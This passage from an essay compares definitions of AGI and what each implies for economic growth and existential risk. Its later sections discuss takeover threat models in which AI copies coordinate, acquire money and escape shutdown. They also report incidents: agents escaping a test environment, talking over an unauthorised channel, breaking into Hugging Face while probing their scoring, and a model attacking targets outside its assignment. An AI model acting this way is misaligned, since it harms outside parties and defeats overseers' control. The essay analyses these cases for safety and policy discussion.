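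Her argument is weaker against the models of 2026, which can spend a long time on a hard problem before answering and can solve mathematics problems that nobody could solve on autopilot. But her point about readers still holds. Someone chatting idly to a stranger online, or at the end of a long evening, will notice much less than the San Diego judges, who knew that one of their partners was a machine and were trying to identify it.

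### Conversation in a real bar

People in bars talk out loud, which is harder to imitate than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that listen and speak, judges correctly identified 84% of conversations between a person and a machine, and 70% of those between two people. The test dates from February, so later systems may sound more natural.

There is less evidence about groups. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a test in which several people and several AIs talk together, on the grounds that Turing's version covers only a small part of how people talk. In a group, a machine has to work out who is speaking to whom and when to keep quiet.

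Language and country matter less than one might expect. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model passed a typed test in Finland, although its prompt gave it some help by including the length of the human's answer. The study concludes that results depend partly on how much participants know about AI. This is one reason the Metaculus question on weak AGI calls for reasonably well-informed judges.

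On the conversational reading, machines have met the standard. The chatbots of 2023 could already hold a loose typed conversation on almost any subject, and by 2025 a model could pass for a person while doing so. Machines don't yet reliably pass for people in speech, but the standard doesn't require that. A sceptic could object that conversation is only one kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that excellent results on one kind of task don't justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. This is a reason to reject the standard, but machines have still met it.

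### Lifting the glass and getting home

The other reading includes everything the drunk person does. Machines can do most of the four examples separately:

| Task | What can do it | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a friend | Face-recognition software | Remembering what the two of them did last summer |
| Follow a quarrel | A language model with a transcript | Separating voices in a noisy room |
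| Find the way home | A phone with a map, or in some cities a self-driving car | Climbing the stairs and opening the front door |
| Lift a glass | A robot arm | Doing so in a crowd, with any glass, without spilling |

But the drunk person does all of this with one brain and without special training. A phone, a car and a robot arm together are not one general system, and neither are the parts of MIRI's Kludge AI.

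Abilities that seem easy are often the hardest to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time. We use the older abilities without noticing, so we underestimate them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly told Communications of the ACM that many aspects of human-level intelligence are "invisible to us".

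People who drink enough can have a blackout, in which they talk and walk home but form almost no memories of what happens. A language model without added memory similarly can't remember a conversation after it ends. But a person in a blackout still has decades of memories of particular people and places, and can form new ones again the next day.

### Coffee, Shakespeare and a fight

The best-known test of everyday physical skill is the coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a house it has never seen. AGI Society lists it among the proposed tests of AGI and attributes it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A sensible version of the test would exclude robots with a built-in coffee machine.

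A drunk person could probably pass the coffee-making test, if slowly. But a robot that passed might still be unable to do much else, because once a test is famous, engineers can train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it makes coffee very well. A better test would choose the chore at random after the robot arrived.

An older list mixes physical and mental skills. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the list is better evidence of what a reporter in 1970 thought an average person could do. Of these tasks, today's language models can read Shakespeare and tell a joke, while a drunk person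 can tell a joke and have a fight.

Household robots have made progress. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it made mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have people control it remotely for chores it hadn't learned.

These robots have probably improved since, and one may well be able to make coffee in some strangers' kitchens. But no independent test seems to have shown a robot doing so reliably in ordinary homes. As of late 2026, no system is known to combine making coffee with holding a conversation, recognising friends and getting home, so on this reading machines haven't met the standard.

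This reading is also not really the weakest definition of AGI, because a system that did every desk job better than any human would fail it if it had no hands. A paralysed person would also fail, which is a problem for a standard whose purpose is to avoid excluding people.

A definition could count only the mental part of each task, such as recognising the friend and planning the route. Many definitions already leave out the body. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that early ideas of AGI included making coffee and fixing a car, but that most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. On Science Friday's *What Is AGI*, Mitchell said that people don't count plumbing because ChatGPT won't fix your plumbing. If physical skills don't count, today's systems come much closer to matching the drunk person,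 though they still lack a lasting memory of their own experience.

### A downgrade?

Marcus thinks even a typical sober person's abilities are too low a standard for AGI. In 2023 Legg defined AGI as a system that performs better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus called this kind of standard "a huge downgrade in our goals" and compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic. He wants an AGI to do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and be able to tell which tasks it can't do.

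Marcus is right that people should want machines to be reliable, but a definition of AGI doesn't have to describe a machine worth buying. A drunk person still has general intelligence despite being unreliable, whereas a calculator is very reliable but can only do arithmetic. Marcus's earlier definition required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", but he didn't say which human he meant.

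His other worry, which Ng shares, is that companies will use an easy standard to claim AGI early. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* explains that stating the definition openly wouldn't help much, because most people would never hear about it and would keep using the old one. If a company announced AGI because its chatbot could keep up a conversation in a bar, the announcement would be true by the company's definition but would mislead most people who heard it.

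## What each definition implies for economic growth

A chatbot that can only hold a conversation in a bar might have no effect on economic output, while a machine that could do every job would transform the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the economic models of AGI and calls their forecasts "radically assumption-sensitive". One of the most important assumptions is the automation share, the fraction of labour time spent on work that machines can do without people.

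### The tasks that still need people

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks. Building a house takes design, bricklaying and wiring, so a machine that designs houses instantly won't lead to many more houses if there are too few bricklayers. The tasks that machines can't do become the bottleneck.

Suppose each unit of output takes one hour of work on each of ten tasks, and an economy has 1,000 hours of labour, so it can make 100 units. Machines then take over five of the tasks at no cost. If the workers who did those tasks move to the other five, each unit takes five hours of labour, so the economy can make 200 units.

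In general, *L* hours of labour and *N* tasks produce *L*/*N* units. When machines do a share *a* of the tasks, people have only (1 − *a*)*N* tasks left, and output rises to *L*/((1 − *a*)*N*). The gain is therefore

1 / (1 − *a*)

| Automation share | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour |

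Output doubles whenever the share of work left to people halves, so going from 90% to 95% automation raises output by the same factor as going from zero to 50%. Definitions that require "most work" and "all work" therefore imply very different levels of output. This rule breaks down at 100%, where something other than labour would limit output, such as computers, energy or land.

### Relaxing the assumptions

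The simple case assumes that workers move to the other five tasks. If they stay unemployed instead, output doesn't rise, because those tasks still get only 500 hours of labour.

It also assumes that automated work takes no human time. If people still spend a fraction *c* of the original time checking it, the gain falls to 1 / (1 − *a* + *ac*). In OpenAI's GDPval test, *c* was about 0.27. At that rate, automating 90% of work would multiply output by 2.9 instead of 10. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification. If businesses skipped the checks, some of the extra output would only look useful.

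Fixed proportions are another strong assumption. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, proportions are fixed. Between zero and 1, every task is still essential, so even an unlimited amount of some tasks produces only a limited amount of output. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links". They calculate the gain from making machines infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy:

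(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

This formula holds everything else fixed, including the number of workers on the remaining tasks. If labour is the only input and the freed workers move, output rises by a further factor of 1 / (1 − *s*). Automating a third of the economy then has these effects:

| σ | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 1.5 times |
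| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 or more | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so they find that infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth.

None of these formulas specifies how long the increase in output takes. Doubling output over ten years means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold increase over the same period means about 26%. If the tenfold increase took fifty years, growth would average 4.7% a year. The formulas also hold technology fixed. If AI sped up invention, people might become more productive at the remaining tasks too, and output could keep rising.

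### From a definition to an automation share

To apply the model, we need to know how much work is cognitive. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a large US database of occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. The table assumes that these tasks take up 34% of working time and are the only cognitive work. Both assumptions are rough, since nurses and electricians also do a lot of thinking. The table gives the gain in the simple case, after businesses have fully adopted the machines.

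| Definition | Automation share it implies | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation at a bar | None in particular | Possibly no change |
| Metaculus's four tests for weak AGI | None in particular | Possibly no change |
| A well-educated adult's abilities | None in particular, though much desk work uses them | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind's levels, including minimal AGI | None in particular, because they measure skill and not hours | Unknown |
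| METR's "vast majority" of non-physical work, taken as 90% | 31% | 1.4 times |
| All cognitive work | 34% | 1.5 times |
| Superintelligence | At least 34% | At least 1.5 times, plus the effect of its inventions |
| OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", including physical work | Over 50% | More than 2 times, but limited |
| All work, as in Nilsson's strictest test | 100% | No limit from labour |

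The definitions rank differently by growth than by difficulty. Hassabis's AGI has to match Einstein, but if it can't do physical work, it frees fewer workers than a machine that does most jobs only competently. An accountant can move to other work once a machine does the accounts acceptably, even if it can't devise a new theory of physics. The simple case leaves out the main way genius would raise growth, which is by producing new technology, including better robots.

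The growth implied by the charter's definition depends heavily on whether it includes physical work. If it means only most desk work, the share of work automated could be as low as 17%, and output would rise by about a fifth.

### Economists' estimates

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he thought AI might add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. Both forecasts were near-term and made before AI agents could work alone for hours, so they are a poor guide to the effects of AGI.

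Jones and Tonetti base their own forecasts on the history of automation. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth therefore came from giving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023. But Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated. If businesses automated only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year.

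They then simulate two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model omits would become scarce first. The fast simulation starts with 4.2% growth. The US economy grew by 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), so it isn't on that path yet.

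If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In a separate essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

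Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. That forecast is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth rates also explode once machines do everything.

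*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios, in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34% more, which shows that non-cognitive work is the bottleneck.

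Even this scenario falls short of METR's definition of AGI, because people still do more than half of cognitive work. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They work with a company that sells AI, but their modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

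### When machines can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a much stronger kind of AGI, which makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which isn't essential for growth. As compute becomes abundant, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Output then depends on a sum:

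*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and *A* converts compute into output. This version of the formula leaves out supplementary work that only people do. People still add to output by saving compute, but their contribution has a ceiling, while *Q* can keep growing. Output eventually grows as fast as compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI if labour and compute were the only scarce resources.

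These effects could take a long time to appear. Suppose that any worker can do any job, that every job takes the same amount of compute, and that doing all the human work would take 100 units of compute. If the economy starts with one unit and compute grows by 50% a year, output grows by only 0.5% in the first year. After ten years it grows by about 18% a year, and after twenty by about 48%. Restrepo's figures suggest that compute could be scarce at first. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If AGI needed as much compute as a brain, that capacity could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Computing capacity has grown since then, and AGI might be more efficient than a brain, but discovering AGI wouldn't by itself supply billions of workers.

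Restrepo finds that AGI doesn't necessarily make growth explode, even if it also does science. If compute grows at a rate *g*, output grows at *g* × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With *g* at 30% and β at 3, output grows by 40% a year, which is extraordinarily fast but steady. But he assumes that compute growth doesn't depend on output. In Jones and Tonetti's fully automated economy, extra output pays for more research, which improves the machines, which then produce still more output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also links investment, compute and automation. So economists who agree that machines do everything can still disagree about whether growth explodes, depending on whether they assume that a richer economy builds and improves its machines faster.

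A machine that can do all cognitive work doesn't meet Restrepo's definition. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task still can't be automated, human labour stays a bottleneck however much compute there is.

### Could remote work be enough?

Epoch AI estimates that automating only remote work would roughly double US GDP if the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work (σ) is 0.5, and raise it more than tenfold if σ is 10. It considers the larger increase more likely. For both estimates, it assumes that about half of the displaced workers move to other tasks and that data centres host the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 times the current number of remote workers.

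Epoch AI argues for the higher figure by pointing out that about a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and part of that fall came from millions of people who stopped working altogether. This suggests that remote work can replace a lot of in-person work. But accountants who switched were still doing accounts at home. The pandemic showed that many jobs don't need an office, but not that a thousand times as many accountants could make up for a shortage of builders. Epoch AI acknowledges that many more tasks may have been suitable for remote work than its count of 34% suggests, but argues that this would also imply a large gain from automation.

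Most economists expect much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress in AI by 2030. The blog Marginal Revolution reports that they expected annual growth to reach 3.5% by 2050 in that scenario. Even if growth were 3.5% instead of 2.4% every year from 2030 to 2050, output would be only about 24% higher, roughly the same gain as from automating a fifth of work in the simple case. Economists who forecast this must expect slow adoption, severe bottlenecks or both.

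### Slow growth with AGI, or without the label

Cowen, who called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in 2025, also expects it to affect the economy slowly. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that he blames institutions more than AI. He says economists have known for decades how companies could improve their workplace culture, but many companies still don't do it. He also says that most jobs involve the physical world and that capable robots are far off. He thinks investors agree, because Nvidia's shares had risen sharply while most other companies traded at normal valuations.

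According to the summary, he guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point to GDP per quarter. At two points a year, the economy after twenty years would be about 47% larger than if it had kept growing at 2.4%. In the simple case, automating about a third of all work produces the same gain, so this "slow" takeoff would still be very large. If the unit in the summary is wrong and he meant half a point a year, the gain would be about 10%.

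Narayanan and Kapoor of AI Snake Oil expect slow change for similar reasons, but unlike Cowen they don't think it matters whether o3 is AGI. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. They expect the weakest sector to limit long-run growth, and people to move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. They also argue that nobody can test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at most work. A medical researcher's job, for example, depends partly on what experiments society allows, and nobody should let an AI run large trials on people by itself.

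Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capability isn't the same as its use, but their comparison with electricity weakens as the definition of AGI gets stricter. A machine that could do most work could do much of the work of its own adoption, such as redesigning factories and retraining staff, which electric motors couldn't do. Laws, construction and people's trust would still slow adoption, so it might take years, but the decades it took in the past aren't a reliable guide. If machines could do all work, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back the weakest sector. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore fits AGI as Cowen uses the term much better than AGI as Restrepo uses it.

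### Productivity, output and jobs in 2026

So far, the large effects haven't appeared. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described the effects on the labour market as "relatively muted", even though AI use had grown rapidly. Studies of starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI have had mixed results. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is consistent with both their modest scenario and the early stage of a more extreme one.

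AI has spread faster than those effects might suggest. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers now gives AI tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This is good evidence that people are delegating work to AI, but it doesn't show what share of their work AI does or how long they spend checking the results.

Official figures may also understate US GDP growth because they omit most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. Epoch AI estimates that this omission lowers measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach two points by 2028. But this income comes from selling chips, so it doesn't show that the businesses using them have become more productive.

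### Have the growth forecasts failed?

Restrepo's and Epoch AI's forecasts of explosive growth assume machines that can do all work or all remote work, and no system of late 2026 is known to do either. Even if AGI has arrived by Cowen's or Huang's weaker definition and GDP has barely moved, that doesn't refute the forecasts.

Even if a system met the right definition, fast economic growth would not necessarily follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its deployment and of its effect on society. In the example based on Restrepo's model, machines can do every job from the first day, but output grows by only 0.5% in the first year because compute is so scarce.

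Slow growth rules out AGI only if the definition of AGI requires fast growth. METR lists one such definition, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which requires world GDP to grow by 10%. By that standard, AGI clearly hasn't arrived. But a forecast that Nadella's AGI will bring rapid growth is true by definition, so it doesn't help predict what AI will do.

Disappointing growth counts against some predictions. Anyone who said in 2023 that the chatbots of that year would double the growth rate by 2026 was wrong. The task model would also be in doubt if machines took over half of all work at little cost, the displaced workers found other jobs, and output still didn't rise, but nothing like that has happened yet.

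People who expect explosive growth could misuse this defence by claiming after every disappointing year that real AGI is still to come. To avoid that, they should say in advance how much work machines will do, by when, and how much output will rise. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios specify most of this. They differ little until after 2027, so GDP figures for 2026 can't show which is closest, but by 2030 the scenarios should be much easier to tell apart. If AI is doing almost half of cognitive work by then and GDP is only slightly above its old trend, the model behind the extreme scenario will have failed.

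## What each definition implies for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of something comparably bad and permanent, such as people losing control of the future to machines. Economic growth depends on how much work machines can do, but existential risk depends more on a few particular abilities. A machine that could only design a deadly virus would barely affect GDP until someone released the virus, while one that did every clerical job might be harmless.

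The definitions of AGI also don't specify a system's goals. Any argument that AGI could kill us therefore needs the further premise that either the system would pursue goals people don't share or someone would use it to do harm.

### What the arguments require

Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". A machine could fall far short of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine and still start this process. For example, it might be bad at poetry but better than the best engineers at designing AI.

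Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely, because they train it instead of designing it part by part. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use up the resources people need to live, and that nobody could stop it. Their argument applies only to AI that is far more capable than people, or AI that can improve AI to that level.

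Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity, even without superintelligence, if there were enough of them and they worked together.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different list of requirements in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A system must have advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness, which means understanding what it could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step from there to catastrophe, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

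| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to take power from humanity permanently | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

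Multiplying these gives about 5%, although he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The table below matches these requirements to the definitions of AGI. It covers only abilities, not goals:

| Definition | Improves AI or far exceeds people (Good, Yudkowsky and Soares) | Human-level in huge numbers (Karnofsky) | Capability, planning and awareness (Carlsmith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at a bar | No | No | No |
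| Metaculus's four tests for weak AGI | No | No | No |
| A typical or well-educated adult's abilities | No | Perhaps, with enough copies | Not guaranteed |
| OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" | Not guaranteed, as AI research is a tiny part of paid work | Probably, with enough copies | Probably |
| Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Probably | Yes, with enough copies | Probably, if it can plan |
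| All cognitive work | Yes | Yes, with enough copies | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Yes | More than enough | Yes, if it acts on plans of its own |

Skill in conversation isn't enough for any of the arguments for existential risk to apply. A chatbot that can talk about football and divorce can't necessarily design a better chatbot, and running a hundred million copies of it might only produce more conversation. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list, but he means persuading people better than the best human can, which is much harder than passing for human. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, many people at the company found it strange how much daily life carried on as before, though this is less strange if large changes depend on abilities other than conversation.

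### Copies, speed and cost

A single machine of typical human ability doesn't endanger humanity, just as one more typical person doesn't. That level of ability matters for existential risk mainly because a company could copy the machine, run it fast and pay very little for its work.

Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is possible because training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training takes *T* operations and one copy uses *c* operations a second, the number of copies is

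*T* / (*c* × 31.5 million)

since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. If *T* is 10^30 and *c* is 10^14, for example, the answer is about 317 million copies. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies wouldn't need to sleep.

The number of copies depends heavily on *c*. Restrepo's figures for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. The low end would reduce the number to about 3 million, and the high end to about 32,000, fewer than many companies employ. So the calculation shows that a human-level system could have a huge number of copies, but not that the first one will.

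Speed and cost matter too. Suppose a company has a system exactly as good at desk work as a typical office worker, and that:

- the company has 500,000 chips, each running one copy
- each copy works five times as fast as a person
- a copy works 168 hours a week and a person works 40
- each chip costs $3 an hour to run

Each copy does as much work as 21 people (5 × 168 / 40). The system is no more skilled than before, but all the copies together do the work of 10.5 million people for about $13 billion a year, or 60 cents per hour of human work.

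Ten million copies of an AI that matches a typical office worker couldn't do everything that ten million people can, because a real population includes virologists and hackers. But the copies might make up for this by learning. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre points out that developers can copy an AI along with whatever it has learned, and can merge what different copies know. If one copy learned to break into banks, all of them could soon do it. Hassabis says today's systems can't learn on the job, and a system with that limitation would be less dangerous.

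Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to work together against people before anyone switches them off. They would start out on someone else's computers, but he suggests that they could earn or steal money, recruit human helpers and set up computers beyond the original owners' reach. That is plausible for a large population of very capable systems, but it is a further assumption.

### Dangerous in one field

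AI could be seriously dangerous without being AGI. Carlsmith requires advanced capability at only some tasks, so a system with uneven abilities could meet his conditions while failing most definitions of AGI. For example, a system that has no long-term memory of its users and can't make coffee could still be better than anyone at breaking into computers.

This is close to what AI companies reported in 2026. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserves this level for systems that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

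The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's September report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs by tampering with software the targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. These were simulations without the usual safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the released model would do it.

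The findings on biology are less clear-cut. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping to make *novel* chemical or biological weapons. An engineered pandemic could kill a very large number of people, so this threshold is relevant to existential risk even though it doesn't measure general intelligence.

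However, a serious danger isn't always existential. Shutting down a country's power grid would be a catastrophe, but most people in the world would survive it. A narrow system would probably need human attackers to choose its targets and do the physical work, so this risk differs from that of a machine taking control for itself.

### Machines that do AI research

AI research is the field that matters most for Good's argument. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also says that people supervised this work and that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to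 intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried a more independent test by giving AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at producing research that experts accept.

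Under the bottleneck formula from the economic models, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if machines did 26% of it instantly and researchers moved to the rest. The speedup would be smaller if people had to check the results. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. But he thinks AI could help find better training methods as early as 2027.

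Even full automation of research wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first improved system takes 12 months to build, and each new system halves the time needed to build the next. Any number of generations would then take less than 24 months in total (12 + 6 + 3 + …), until progress reached some physical limit. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every generation takes 12 months and there is no explosion.

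In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that several things could slow research down, including the cost of computing, the need to collect data from people and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They concede that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for AI that improves itself. They don't think definitions of AGI can provide this warning, because AGI might arrive long before self-improvement or long after it. They are right, since a system could match a typical adult and be no use in AI research, and a system could be excellent at AI research and able to do little else.

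### Is capability the same as power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that the arguments for existential risk confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is its ability to change the world, which depends on what people let it control. In Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", for example, they count proving a theorem as a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments as powers that someone has to grant. They argue that people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary.

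A high test score does not prove that humans are about to lose control, because a brilliant system that can only answer questions is much less dangerous than the same system with a bank account and a laboratory.

But some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system good enough at hacking can gain access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Exame, METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the environment was poorly designed and that OpenAI could still shut the agents down. Even so, the agents gained power that the people in charge had decided to withhold.

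Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is also hard to reconcile with their view that AI capabilities spread quickly between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6–12 months behind American ones. If so, one careful company keeping its AI as a tool isn't enough, because others will soon have equally capable systems and may give them more freedom. They discuss arms races and power-seeking elsewhere, and their answer again relies on incentives and regulation. That approach would make I. J. Good's machine safe only if the incentives worked on everyone who could build one.

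### Two bad arguments

People who switch definitions can reach alarming or reassuring conclusions about existential risk from the same starting point. The alarming version is:

1. AGI is here.
2. AGI could kill us all.
3. Therefore, we are in immediate danger.

The first line is true if AGI means a machine that can talk about almost anything. The second line is plausible if AGI means something far beyond the best humans, or human-level systems in enormous numbers. The argument works only if "AGI" has the same meaning in both lines:

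| Meaning of "AGI" in both lines | Is it here? | Could it kill us all? |
|---|---|---|
| Can hold a conversation at a bar | Yes | Not with that skill alone |
| Matches a typical adult at most cognitive tasks | Arguably | Perhaps, with enough copies working together |
| Far exceeds the best humans in practically every field | There is no good evidence that it is | Plausibly |

No row has a clear yes to both questions. Even if one did, "could" wouldn't imply immediate danger. If Carlsmith's first step were certain and his other figures stayed the same, his estimate of the risk over the decades to 2070 would rise from about 5% to about 8%. We might be in danger for some other reason, such as Astra's hacking skills, but we can make that argument without the word "AGI".

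The reassuring version is:

1. AGI is here.
2. People warned that AGI would kill us all.
3. We are still alive.
4. Therefore, the warnings were wrong.

The AGI that has arguably arrived can converse or do many desk tasks, but the best-known warnings were about machines that could outthink or outnumber humanity. Many warnings were also probabilistic. Carlsmith originally estimated about a 95% chance that humanity would avoid this kind of catastrophe until 2070, so he expected humanity to be alive in 2026.

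The warnings can still be tested. If systems that met all of Carlsmith's conditions were in wide use for twenty years and never sought power in unintended ways, his fourth step would look much too pessimistic. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence in the other direction. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, a far more limited goal than taking over the world, but they broke into another company's systems to do it.

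### What policy uses instead

Safety rules mostly don't depend on whether a system is AGI. Instead, developers set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, and decide in advance what precautions each one requires. A 2025 draft report for California's government called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", as quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. Thresholds allow the dangerous ability to be measured directly, but the company usually does the measuring, and crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI began rolling out Astra, with restrictions, two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical level.

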